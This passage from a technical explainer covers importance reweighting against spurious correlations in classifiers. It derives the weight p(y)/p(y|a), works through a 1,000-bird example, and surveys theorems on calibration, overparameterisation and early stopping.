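$$p(y,a,x)=p(a)\,p(y\mid a)\,p(x\mid y,a).$$

For Waterbirds, this amounts to drawing a background, then a kind of bird given the background, then a picture that shows both. The correlation sits entirely in the middle factor. If the background had no bearing on the bird, that factor would be *p*(*y*), the overall share of the label. Multiplying by

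$$w=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid a)}$$

makes exactly this replacement:

$$w\,p(y,a,x)=p(a)\,p(y)\,p(x\mid y,a).$$

Summing the weighted distribution over all inputs *x* gives *p*(*a*) *p*(*y*), so label and attribute are independent in the weighted data. The weighting does not change the overall proportions of the labels or of the attribute values.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) derive this weight for their method NURD in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They call the spurious attribute the "nuisance" and the reweighted distribution the nuisance-randomised distribution. In their example of cows and penguins, either animal is equally likely to appear on grass or snow under this distribution.

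The weight is the same for every sample in a group, so it does not change which pictures are typical of the group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) instead describes a rule whose weights vary within a group. Its average weights in the two small Waterbirds groups are 6.32 and 10.19, but the middle half of the weights for waterbirds on land runs from 0.91 to 16.07, so the rule can balance the groups and still change which of these pictures influence training most.

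Other weights also produce independence, because multiplying *w* by any function of the label alone, or of the attribute alone, keeps the weighted distribution a product of a label factor and an attribute factor. Do and colleagues use 1/*p*(*y* | *a*), which also gives every label the same total weight. The group weights from the first section equalise both the labels and the backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 15 from *p*(*y*)/*p*(*y* | *a*) and about 21 from the group weights. Waterbirds carry 23% of the total weight with the former and 50% with the latter. With either set of weights, the background gives no information about the label.

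### An example with 1,000 samples

Suppose a dataset has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and 95% of each appear on the matching background.

| Group | Samples | Share of this label on this background | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 0.95 | 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0.05 | 0.5/0.05 = 10 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0.05 | 0.5/0.05 = 10 | 250 |
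| Landbird on land | 475 | 0.95 | 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 | 250 |

The odds that a bird on water is a waterbird are 19 to 1 before weighting and even afterwards. Multiplying all the weights by the same number just rescales the loss, so only their ratio matters, which is 10/0.526 = 19. If the error set in *Just Train Twice* contained exactly the 50 bias-conflicting samples, repeating each of them 19 times would have the same effect as these weights.

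Balancing the weights makes estimates less precise. Fifty pictures now carry half of the total weight, so their chance peculiarities count ten times as much as before. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which is about 190 here. An average over the 1,000 weighted samples is roughly as precise as one over 190 equally weighted samples.

Permutation weighting gives the same weights without estimating *p*(*y* | *a*). *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses this technique. Enouen and Galhotra shuffle the labels in a copy of the data and train a classifier to tell the shuffled pairs of label and attribute from the real ones. If η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the weight is η/(1 − η). In the example, the pair "waterbird, land" occurs 25 times in the real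 data and about 250 times in the shuffled copy, so its weight is 10, as in the table. The technique also works for numerical attributes, but someone must first supply the attribute. Enouen and Galhotra take it from a model's scores for concepts that an expert has marked as irrelevant. They warn that training can become unstable when a few samples get very large weights.

### What the derivation assumes

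The weighted data are a guide to new data only if nothing changes except the relation between attribute and label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues express this by writing the distribution in any setting *D* as

$$p_D(y,a,x)=p(y)\,p_D(a\mid y)\,p(x\mid y,a),$$

where only the middle factor depends on *D*. Photographs from another lake, where ducks spend more time ashore, would fit this description. Photographs from a different camera would not, because they change what a waterbird on land looks like. Neither would a new mix of species. If the waterbirds on land in the training set happened to be mostly ducks, the weights would make ducks count more, and the main classifier would learn little about gulls on land. The formula also holds the shares of the labels fixed, although Puli and colleagues note that one can adjust for new shares if they are known.

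Every combination of label and attribute must also occur, a condition that statisticians call positivity. If no waterbird appeared on land, *p*(*y* | *a*) would be zero and the weight would be undefined. This is stricter than the earlier requirement that some bias-conflicting samples exist. Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, which give 90 bias-conflicting combinations. Its most skewed version has about 300 bias-conflicting images, an average of about three per combination.

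Finally, the auxiliary classifier has to estimate *p*(*y* | *a*), not just misclassify the bias-conflicting samples. In the example, it could misclassify exactly those samples by giving them all *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.4 or all 0.001, but their weights would then be 1.25 or 500 instead of 10. To keep memorised labels from affecting the weights, Puli and colleagues (2021) use cross-fitting, in which they split the training data and compute each sample's weight with a model trained on the other parts. None of these steps identifies which property of the input is spurious, and the next section gives a theorem that the training data alone cannot determine this.

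### The same weight in causal inference

Statisticians use inverse propensity weighting to estimate the effect of a treatment from records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Suppose doctors give a drug to 90% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill ones. A plain comparison would make the drug look harmful, because the patients who took it were already sicker. Inverse propensity weighting weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received, which is called the propensity score. This removes the difference in severity between the treated and the untreated.

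Do and colleagues carry this over to classification. The spurious attribute takes the place of severity, and the property that defines the class, such as the bird itself, takes the place of the drug. They call this property *u*. The label is the outcome. The quantity of interest is the probability of the label if one could set *u* by intervention, without changing how often each background occurs:

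$$p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(u))=\sum_a \frac{p(y,u,a)}{p(u\mid a)}=\sum_a p(a)\,p(y\mid u,a).$$

They show that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the average negative logarithm of this probability. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the negative logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms. The two are equal when the classifier gives the same prediction for a bird on every background, which is what the method aims for. The causal reading again requires positivity, and it also requires that no other hidden factor affects both *u* and the label.

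The analogy is weaker where Do and colleagues replace *p*(*u* | *a*) with *p*(*y* | *a*) because *u* is unobserved. This substitution is harmless if the label always matches the object in the picture. In the version of Colored MNIST that Puli, Zhang and colleagues use, the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time and the colour agrees with it 90% of the time, so the colour matches the digit in only 70% of the images. Weights based on the digit would have a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, whereas making colour and label independent takes a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

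### The effect on a single prediction

A different argument leads to the same weight. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, ask what the best possible main classifier would predict for a given input. They assume that the intended features and the spurious attribute are independent once the label is known. The two then contribute separate evidence about the label, and the probabilities multiply:

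$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid a)\,p(y\mid s)}{p(y)},$$

where *s* stands for the intended features. Training with the weight 1/*p<sub>b</sub>* moves the best prediction from *p*(*y* | *x*) to something proportional to *p*(*y* | *x*)/*p<sub>b</sub>*. If *p<sub>b</sub>* equals *p*(*y* | *a*) and the labels are equally common, the attribute cancels and *p*(*y* | *s*) remains.

If a picture in the 1,000-sample dataset shows a waterbird on land, and the bird's shape alone would justify a probability of 0.9 for "waterbird", the shape gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour and the background gives odds of 19 to 1 against. Together they give a probability of about 0.32, so a flawless classifier trained in the standard way would answer "landbird". Dividing by the auxiliary classifier's probabilities, 0.05 for "waterbird" and 0.95 for "landbird", brings the odds back to 9 to 1.

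Xiong and colleagues point out that the product of experts has the same optimum. The combined prediction has to match *p*(*y* | *x*), so the main classifier must supply what remains after dividing by *p<sub>b</sub>*. This derivation therefore applies to the residual method of He and colleagues, which has no explicit weights, but not to a variant by Clark and colleagues in which a trainable factor sets how much the auxiliary classifier counts.

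### Testing the other rules

The remaining rules were designed to give hard samples more influence, not to produce independence. The table below shows how close they come to independence by giving how often an attribute value appears with its usual label in the weighted data. It assumes an ideal auxiliary classifier (*p<sub>b</sub>* = *p*(*y* | *a*)), equally common labels and 95% alignment. In the ten-label case, the bias-conflicting samples are spread evenly over the other nine labels.

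| Weight | Two labels (independence: 50%) | Ten labels (independence: 10%) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | – |
| *p*(*y*)/*p<sub>b</sub>* or 1/*p<sub>b</sub>* | 50% | 10% | Derived |
| 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* | 50% | 49% | Heuristic, exact for two labels |
| (1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*)² | 5% | 5% | Heuristic |
| Gradient length (PGD) | 50% | 42% | Heuristic, exact for two labels |
| λ = 19 for errors | 50% | 50% | Heuristic, exact for two labels at this λ |
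| λ = 100 for errors | 16% | 16% | Heuristic |
| CE<sub>*B*</sub>/(CE<sub>*B*</sub> + CE<sub>*D*</sub>) with *p<sub>m</sub>* = 0.9 | 87% | 86% | Heuristic |

The weight 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* works for two labels because it is then the probability of the other label. On a water background, waterbirds have a share of 0.95 and a weight of 0.05, and landbirds have a share of 0.05 and a weight of 0.95. Share times weight is the same for both, and this holds for any degree of alignment. With ten labels, a bias-conflicting sample has a weight of 0.994. The usual label has a weighted share of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, against 0.0497 for the other nine together, so its probability given the attribute is still 49%. With stronger alignment, it still has slightly less than half of the total. The three-label text datasets lie in between. If an attribute value goes with the three labels in proportions of 0.8,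 0.1 and 0.1, this weight lowers the first from 80% to 47%, when it should be 33%.

Puli and colleagues describe a more general form, (1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*)<sup>γ</sup>, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. With two labels and γ = 2, the correlation reverses, and a bird on a water background has a 95% probability of being a landbird. In the ten-label case, a γ of about 1.7 would happen to balance the data.

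PGD, which Do and colleagues compare with their own method, draws each sample with a probability proportional to the length of the gradient in the auxiliary classifier's last layer. If the feature vectors entering that layer have the same length for all samples, the gradient's length is proportional to 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* when there are two labels. With ten labels, it approximates the target somewhat better than 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* does, but is still far from it.

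A fixed repetition factor λ removes the correlation only if λ has the right value. With ten labels, λ would have to be 171 instead of 19, because each of the nine other labels has to match the total weight of the usual one. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses weights of this kind, *k*<sub>1</sub>/ρ for bias-aligned and *k*<sub>2</sub>/(1 − ρ) for bias-conflicting samples, where ρ is the share of bias-aligned samples. With *C* equally common labels and evenly spread conflicts, these weights produce independence only if *k*<sub>2</sub> = (*C* − 1)*k*<sub>1</sub>. A factor that is too large reverses the correlation. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 100 for Waterbirds, which would reverse the correlation if the error set were perfect. This suggests that the best λ for Waterbirds compensates for an imperfect error set.

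For some data, no λ removes the correlation. Suppose 28% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, and 8% of the others. An auxiliary classifier whose only input is the mention predicts "non-toxic" every time, so its error set is exactly the toxic comments. Repeating them makes toxic comments more common both with and without the mention, but the odds of toxicity are still about 4.5 times as high for comments with the mention as for those without. The weights 1/*p<sub>b</sub>* and 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* would both remove the difference, because they depend on how probable each label is, not just on which is more probable.

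The weight in *Learning from Failure* has no fixed value to test because it depends on the main classifier's predictions. In the two-label example, the ratio between the weights passes through the correct value of 19 when the main classifier gives every sample a probability of about 0.25. In practice, the generalized cross-entropy loss makes the auxiliary classifier much more extreme than the table assumes. For a classifier that sees only the attribute, with two labels, minimising this loss raises the odds under *p*(*y* | *a*) to the power 1/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.7, odds of 19 to 1 become about 18,000 to 1.

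This also matters for the method of Do and colleagues. They derive their formula, but the loss they use to train the auxiliary classifier does not estimate the probability in that formula. If training reached its optimum, 1/*p<sub>b</sub>* would be around 18,000 for a bias-conflicting sample in the two-label example, instead of the correct 20. The limit γ would then determine the weight, and the method would behave like a fixed repetition factor.

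Rules that fall short of independence are not necessarily worse in practice. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, show that the derived weights are optimal only as the number of samples goes to infinity. With limited data, they reduce the systematic error but make the result depend more on the few samples with large weights. Holstege and colleagues work out the best compromise for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their average level. If the smaller group makes up a share *p*<sub>tr</sub> of the training data and *p*<sub>te</sub> of the test data, the weights should give it a share of approximately

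$$p^*=\frac{p_{te}+\eta\,p_{tr}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})},$$

where *n* is the number of samples, *d* the number of features, σ² the variance of the noise and Δ the difference between the groups. With 1,000 samples, a training share of 5%, a test share of 50%, and σ² and Δ both equal to 1, the best share is 42% for 9 features and only about 20% for 99. Neural networks are not linear regressions, so the figures do not carry over, but the direction of the effect probably does when the smallest group has 56 images.

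### How errors in the auxiliary classifier carry over

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that an imperfect auxiliary classifier can do. Their Proposition 1 concerns a classifier that sees a corrupted input *T*(*x*), such as an image with shuffled patches, so that *p<sub>b</sub>* = *p*(*y* | *T*(*x*)). Let *p*<sub>⊥</sub> be the ideal weighted distribution, in which label and attribute are independent, and *p<sub>T</sub>* the one that results from using *p<sub>b</sub>* in the weights. If

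$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\perp}\!\left[\frac{1}{p_b^2}\right]\le m^2\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p_\perp}\!\left[\bigl(p_b-p(y\mid a)\bigr)^2\right]=\epsilon^2,$$

then

$$\lVert p_\perp-p_T\rVert_1\le m\,\epsilon .$$

The left side adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions over all labels and inputs. This error in the weighted data is at most ε, the typical error of the auxiliary classifier, times *m*, a factor that is large when the classifier gives some recorded labels very low probabilities. Replacing *p*(*y* | *a*) by *p<sub>b</sub>* changes a sample's weight by a fraction |*p<sub>b</sub>* − *p*(*y* | *a*)|/*p<sub>b</sub>* of its correct value. The bound follows from averaging this fraction over the ideal distribution and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which separates the average into the factors ε and *m*.

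Suppose the auxiliary classifier in the 1,000-sample example gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 instead of the correct 0.95 and 0.05. Then ε = 0.05, *m* is about 7.1, and the bound is 0.36, while the actual distance is 0.28. The weights are 0.556 and 5, and the groups have total weights of 264 and 125. The background still predicts the bird correctly 68% of the time, so an error of five percentage points leaves a good part of the correlation in place. Overconfident errors can do even more harm, because *m* grows as the smallest probabilities approach zero.

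The bound is zero if the corruption removes everything about the content that the attribute does not already reveal and keeps everything about the attribute that helps predict the label. Puli and colleagues construct an example that meets both conditions exactly. The input consists of three numbers of equal size, one with its sign reversed. The label is the position of that number, and the size is the spurious attribute. Shuffling the numbers hides the position, but their sum still reveals the size. For photographs, nobody can check the conditions without attribute labels, because ε compares the auxiliary classifier with the unknown *p*(*y* | *a*).

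### Features that mix label and attribute

Even perfect weights make only the attribute itself uninformative about the label. Input features that depend jointly on the label and the attribute can still help predict the label in the weighted data without being reliable elsewhere.

Suppose waterbirds are slightly brighter than landbirds and water is much brighter than land. Let a picture's brightness be *y* + 2*a* plus noise, where *y* is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and *a* is +1 for water and −1 for land. In the weighted data, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background's contribution averages out. Pictures of waterbirds have an average brightness of 1 and pictures of landbirds −1. A classifier can therefore lower its weighted loss by learning that bright pictures show waterbirds. In a place where 90% of the waterbirds are on land and 90% of the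 landbirds are on water, the averages are −0.6 for waterbirds and 0.6 for landbirds, and the rule is wrong more often than right.

Puli and colleagues identified this problem in the 2021 paper, using an example with two noisy features that behave like *y* − *a* and *y* + *a*. Each is unreliable on its own, but their sum depends only on the label. They restrict the main classifier to a representation *r*(*x*), a summary of the input, chosen so that, given *r*(*x*), the attribute doesn't help predict the label in the weighted data. Brightness alone fails this test because, for a picture of medium brightness, knowing that the background is land makes a waterbird more likely. They prove that a classifier based on a representation that passes does at least as well in every setting as one that ignores the input and predicts from label frequencies. Among the representations that pass, the one most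 informative about the label in the weighted data is the best in every setting. To find it, they add a penalty to the weighted loss that grows with the statistical dependence between the attribute and the label and representation taken together.

Weights alone are enough if the complete input already passes the test, which it does whenever the attribute can be determined from the input without error. The background label then gives the classifier no information that the image lacks. Such a classifier could subtract the background's brightness and classify the bird from what is left. In the later paper, Puli and colleagues use this argument to drop the penalty, because the corrupted image is computed from the original and random noise and so contains no information about the label that the original lacks. However, the argument applies to the best possible classifier on the weighted data. A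 real network may use overall brightness if that is easier to learn than separating the bird from its background.

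## Theory: when the weights fail

The derivation of the weights assumes that the attribute is known, the probabilities are accurate and the main classifier responds to the weights. In practice, any of these assumptions can fail, and several theorems describe the consequences.

### Why training data cannot reveal the spurious attribute

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues prove that inputs and labels alone are not enough to learn which features to rely on. Their theorem concerns families of settings that differ only in how the label relates to the spurious attribute. For every learning algorithm, there is a family in which one fixed rule is right 90% of the time in every setting, but the algorithm does no better than chance in one setting after training on data from another.

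The proof needs only inputs made of two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with equal probability. In one family of settings, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the bird's shape and *x*<sub>2</sub> is the background, and in the other family the two are swapped. In every setting, the shape matches the label 90% of the time, while the background matches it with a probability ρ that differs between settings.

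At ρ = 0.9, both families produce exactly the same data, two binary numbers that each match the label 90% of the time and go wrong independently of each other. No amount of training data from this setting can show which family they came from. But the two families need different classifiers. Puli and colleagues list all 16 rules for turning two binary numbers into a binary answer. In the shape-first family, only the rule "predict *x*<sub>1</sub>" beats 50% at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. In the other family, the same rule is always wrong at ρ = 0. So whatever rule the algorithm returns, it does no better than chance in some setting of one of the families.

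A compromise rule that answers "waterbird" only if both numbers are +1 does not help, because it is right 95% of the time at ρ = 1 but 45% at ρ = 0. The result depends on allowing the correlation to reverse. If the correlation could at most disappear (ρ = 0.5), the same rule would be right at least 70% of the time in both families, which is better than chance but well short of 90%.

Assuming that the easier feature is the spurious one therefore adds knowledge, just as attribute labels do. In the proof, both features are equally easy to learn, so nothing distinguishes the spurious one. *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* identify it by assuming that a classifier trained on the raw data will rely on it. Puli and colleagues instead use knowledge about the intended feature to decide what to corrupt. Other researchers use several datasets in which the strength of the correlation differs.

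If the assumption is wrong and the bird is easier to learn than the background, the auxiliary classifier learns the bird. Its errors are then the birds with misleading shapes, and giving these more weight trains the main classifier to rely less on shape. Puli and colleagues make the milder point that when an auxiliary classifier partly uses the intended feature, upweighting its errors changes the relation between that feature and the label, although this relation stays the same in the test data.

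The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that real photographs are as ambiguous as two binary numbers. People can usually tell that the lake in a photograph is not part of the duck, but they do so using knowledge from outside the training set. An algorithm that has only the training set cannot check that judgement.

### Wrong probabilities, wrong weights

Even an auxiliary classifier that relies on the right attribute can produce bad weights. For example, if it gives the label suggested by the background a probability of 0.99 instead of the correct 0.95 in the dataset of 1,000 birds, the weight of a bias-conflicting sample rises from 10 to 0.5/0.01 = 50. The 50 bias-conflicting samples then have a total weight of 2,500, while the other 950 samples have a total of about 480. The bias-conflicting samples carry 84% of the weight, which reverses the correlation, so a bird on water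 in the weighted data is probably a landbird.

The opposite error leaves the correlation almost intact. If the auxiliary classifier has partly learned to recognise the birds, it might assign the correct label a probability of 0.5 on each bias-conflicting sample and 0.95 on each bias-aligned one. The bias-conflicting samples then get a weight of 1 each and account for only 9% of the total weight.

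Xiong and colleagues work out how such errors affect the main classifier. Since the best possible main classifier divides *p*(*y* | *x*) by *p<sub>b</sub>*, any error in *p<sub>b</sub>* directly affects its predictions. Their Theorem 1 applies to two equally common labels and relies on the calibration error, which is the difference between the probability the auxiliary classifier gives a label and the label's actual frequency among all samples given that probability. Above a certain threshold, the larger this error is, the less often the main classifier agrees with the answer that the intended features alone would support.

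The threshold depends on how clear the intended features are. Suppose the bird's shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for the correct label, and the background gives odds of 19 to 1 for or against it. The main classifier in effect divides out the auxiliary classifier's odds. It is correct on both backgrounds if those odds are between 19/9 and 19 × 9, or probabilities between 0.68 and 0.994, so the overconfident 0.99 would still give correct answers. If the shape gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, the auxiliary classifier's probability must be between 0.93 and 0.966, and 0.99 leads to wrong answers for birds on their usual background.

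This calculation assumes that the main classifier combines the two kinds of evidence perfectly. If a real network learns the background more easily than the bird, it could well learn the reversed correlation even when the shapes are clear.

Theorem 2 concerns accuracy on test data with the same mix as the training data. The ideal classifier for such data uses both the bird and the background. Reweighting changes its answer exactly when the auxiliary classifier assigns that answer a higher probability than *p*(*y* | *x*) does. In the earlier example of a waterbird on land, the probability of "landbird" is 0.68 given both the bird and the background, but 0.95 given the background alone, so the answer changes to "waterbird". An overconfident auxiliary classifier causes such changes on more inputs. Correcting its confidence can therefore improve accuracy on test data with the training mix as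 well as on data without the correlation.

### Calibrating the auxiliary classifier

The remedy that Xiong and colleagues propose is an extra step between training the auxiliary classifier and computing the weights. They test two standard techniques. *Temperature scaling* divides the classifier's raw scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

$$\tilde p_b=\operatorname{softmax}(z/T).$$

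Here *z* is the vector of scores, one per label, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The procedure chooses the *T* that minimises the cross-entropy loss. A *T* above 1 makes the classifier less confident without changing which label it ranks first. Lowering a probability of 0.99 to 0.95 takes *T* ≈ 1.56. In the idealised case of the previous section, the generalized cross-entropy loss with *q* = 0.7 turned odds of 19 to 1 into about 18,000 to 1. Setting *T* = 1/(1 − *q*) ≈ 3.3 would restore the correct odds.

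*Dirichlet calibration* is more flexible. It applies a fitted linear transformation to the log probabilities, so it can correct each label differently and change the predicted label.

Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration both reduced the measured calibration error. For the claim-only classifier on FEVER, it fell from 7.11 to 6.23 with temperature scaling and to 1.73 with Dirichlet calibration. For an auxiliary classifier trained on 2,000 MultiNLI pairs, as in the method of Utama and colleagues, it fell from 7.41 to 3.07 and 1.45, respectively. The table shows the accuracy of the main classifier trained with inverse-probability weights. The first test set is a version of FEVER built to remove the correlation between claims and labels.

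| Test set and auxiliary classifier | Standard training | Weights, uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric v1, claim only | 56.5% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap features | 61.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| HANS, trained on a small subset | 61.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 68.2% |

The gains from calibration are between 0.7 and 3.5 percentage points. Some are no larger than the spread across the five runs behind each figure, which reached 2.6 points. Dirichlet calibration also raised the word-overlap classifier's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so its results don't reflect better calibration alone.

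The results on ordinary MultiNLI data are better evidence for the theory because calibration moved accuracy in both directions, as Theorem 2 predicts. The word-overlap classifier was overconfident, and calibrating it with the Dirichlet method raised the main classifier's accuracy from 82.5% to 83.7%. The classifier that receives only the second sentence was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered the main classifier's accuracy from 83.1% to 82.5%.

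Calibration made no consistent difference on photographs of nine kinds of object. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because people disagree much less often about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another. When the intended features are clear, the threshold in Theorem 1 is higher, so calibration errors matter less.

Calibration also cannot repair every bad set of weights. In the example where the bias-conflicting samples get a probability of 0.5, half of them are waterbirds, so the classifier is already perfectly calibrated on them. Calibration would only raise the probability for the bias-aligned samples from 0.95 to 1, which would increase the bias-conflicting share of the weight from 9.1% to 9.5%. Even a classifier that recognised every bird would be perfectly calibrated, though its probabilities would be useless for computing weights. Calibration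 fails in these cases because the classifier has learned something about the birds, and comparing its probabilities with the labels cannot detect that.

### Networks that fit every training sample

When a classifier can't fit every training sample, giving some samples a larger weight makes their errors count more and changes which solution is best. But large networks can fit the entire training set, and once the loss on every sample is zero, changing the weights has no effect on the total loss.

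Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 epochs. Networks with different weights gave the same prediction for 82% of the test images, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights but different random starting points. The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could memorise those too.

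The form of the cross-entropy loss explains this. For a sample that the classifier gets right by a wide margin *m* (the score of the correct label minus that of the other), the loss is approximately *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. With a weight *w*, it becomes

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 19 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 19 ≈ 2.9. This reduction is large when typical margins are around 5 but very small when they are around 100. Once a network fits every sample, it can reduce the loss further by scaling up all its scores, so the margins keep growing and the weights matter less.

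For linear classifiers, training converges to the *maximum-margin* solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training samples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) argues that weights cannot change this solution because weighting a sample amounts to repeating it, and extra copies in the same place do not move the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this formally and extends the proof to non-linear networks under additional assumptions.

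Spurious correlations make this worse because the solution that ignores the weights may rely on the background. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes with weights computed from the true groups, so an auxiliary classifier's errors could not affect the results. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of theirs, although their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the training data got below 42.4%.

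Their explanation is based on how many samples a network has to memorise. A network that relies on the background has to memorise only the few bias-conflicting images, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise, and these occur in all groups. If training favours solutions that need less memorisation, it favours networks that rely on the background.

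Sagawa and colleagues prove this for a linear model with many extra noise features, which it can use to memorise individual samples. With enough of these features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, whereas reweighting keeps it below a quarter when they are absent. The theorem requires at least 100 bias-conflicting samples that make up no more than one in 2,001 of the total, so it applies only to datasets with more than 200,000 samples and an extreme correlation. But the same pattern appeared in simulations where 10% of the samples were bias-conflicting.

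Changing the weights during training does not generally solve the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, consider linear models with more parameters than samples, trained on the squared difference between prediction and label. Each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If no input is a linear combination of the others, these steps can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the labels. The model must therefore end there if its training error goes to zero, regardless of how the samples are weighted.

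Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, provided that each sample's weight converges to a positive value. The weights in *Learning from Failure* may not meet this condition, since they depend on the ratio of two losses that may both approach zero. Discarding a sample gives it a weight of zero, which violates the condition. This helps explain why discarding data can work where reweighting fails. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

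### Keeping the weights effective

Early stopping ends training while the margins are still small enough for the weights to matter. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses this phase in a simplified model that treats each sample's internal representation as freely adjustable. If common classes have *R* times as many samples as rare ones, standard training takes about √*R* times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. With weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency, the network learns both at about the same rate. Training reaches the same final state with or without the weights.

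A small network trained on four handwritten digits, two of them ten times rarer than the others, behaved similarly. With standard training, it separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Zhao and Thrampoulidis study rare classes rather than rare combinations of label and background, so their result supports early stopping for spurious correlations only by analogy.

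L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, keeps the scores from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not. Byrd and Lipton find this remedy unsatisfactory because the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of a penalty that has no obvious connection with it. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty must be large enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

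Wang and colleagues instead replace the exponential tail of the cross-entropy loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/*m*, where *m* is the margin. With 1/*m*, doubling all the margins halves every sample's loss, so the relative influence of the weights stays the same however long training continues. For a linear model with one rare and one common class, they prove that the test error becomes small if the weight is close to the cube of the imbalance ratio, whereas the maximum-margin solution has an error of at least one eighth. In experiments with neural networks on CelebA and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

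Weights also keep their effect when the model has fewer parameters than samples, but the usual ratio may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this case because it arises when researchers retrain only a network's last layer. For two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss, the weight on the rare class that minimises the error on the worse class is

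$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},$$

where π<sub>+</sub> and π<sub>−</sub> are the shares of the rare and the common class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of samples. If 5% of the samples are in the rare class and there are 20 samples per feature, the best weight is 37 instead of 19. With ten samples per feature or fewer, no finite weight makes the two errors equal.

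A large network may also need more than the textbook weight before reweighting has any effect. This, like an imperfect error set, could explain why such a large λ worked best for Liu and colleagues on Waterbirds.

### The cost of a few very large weights

In the linear regression of Holstege and colleagues, the part of the expected error that comes from chance variation in the training data is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{p^2}{p_{tr}}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p_{tr}}\right]\frac{d+1}{n},$$

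where *p* is the share of the total weight given to the smaller group and the other symbols are as before. With equal weights, the bracket equals 1. Raising a group from 5% of the samples to half of the weight increases it to 5.3, which matches the effective sample size of 190 in the 1,000-sample example.

That figure assumes that all samples in a group have the same weight. Estimated probabilities vary, and a single extreme value can reduce the effective sample size much further. If the auxiliary classifier assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the label of one bias-conflicting sample, that sample's weight is 5,000, while the other weights sum to 990. The effective sample size then drops from 190 to about 1.4.

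Do and colleagues prevent this by capping the weights at γ, but some of the correlation remains when the cap lowers weights that were correct. Holstege and colleagues instead choose the group weights by optimisation. They train the model on one part of the data, measure its loss on a held-out part reweighted to match the target distribution, and adjust the weights until that loss stops falling. This improved several existing methods, most of all when the dataset or its smallest groups were small. Computing the held-out loss still requires group labels or a good substitute.

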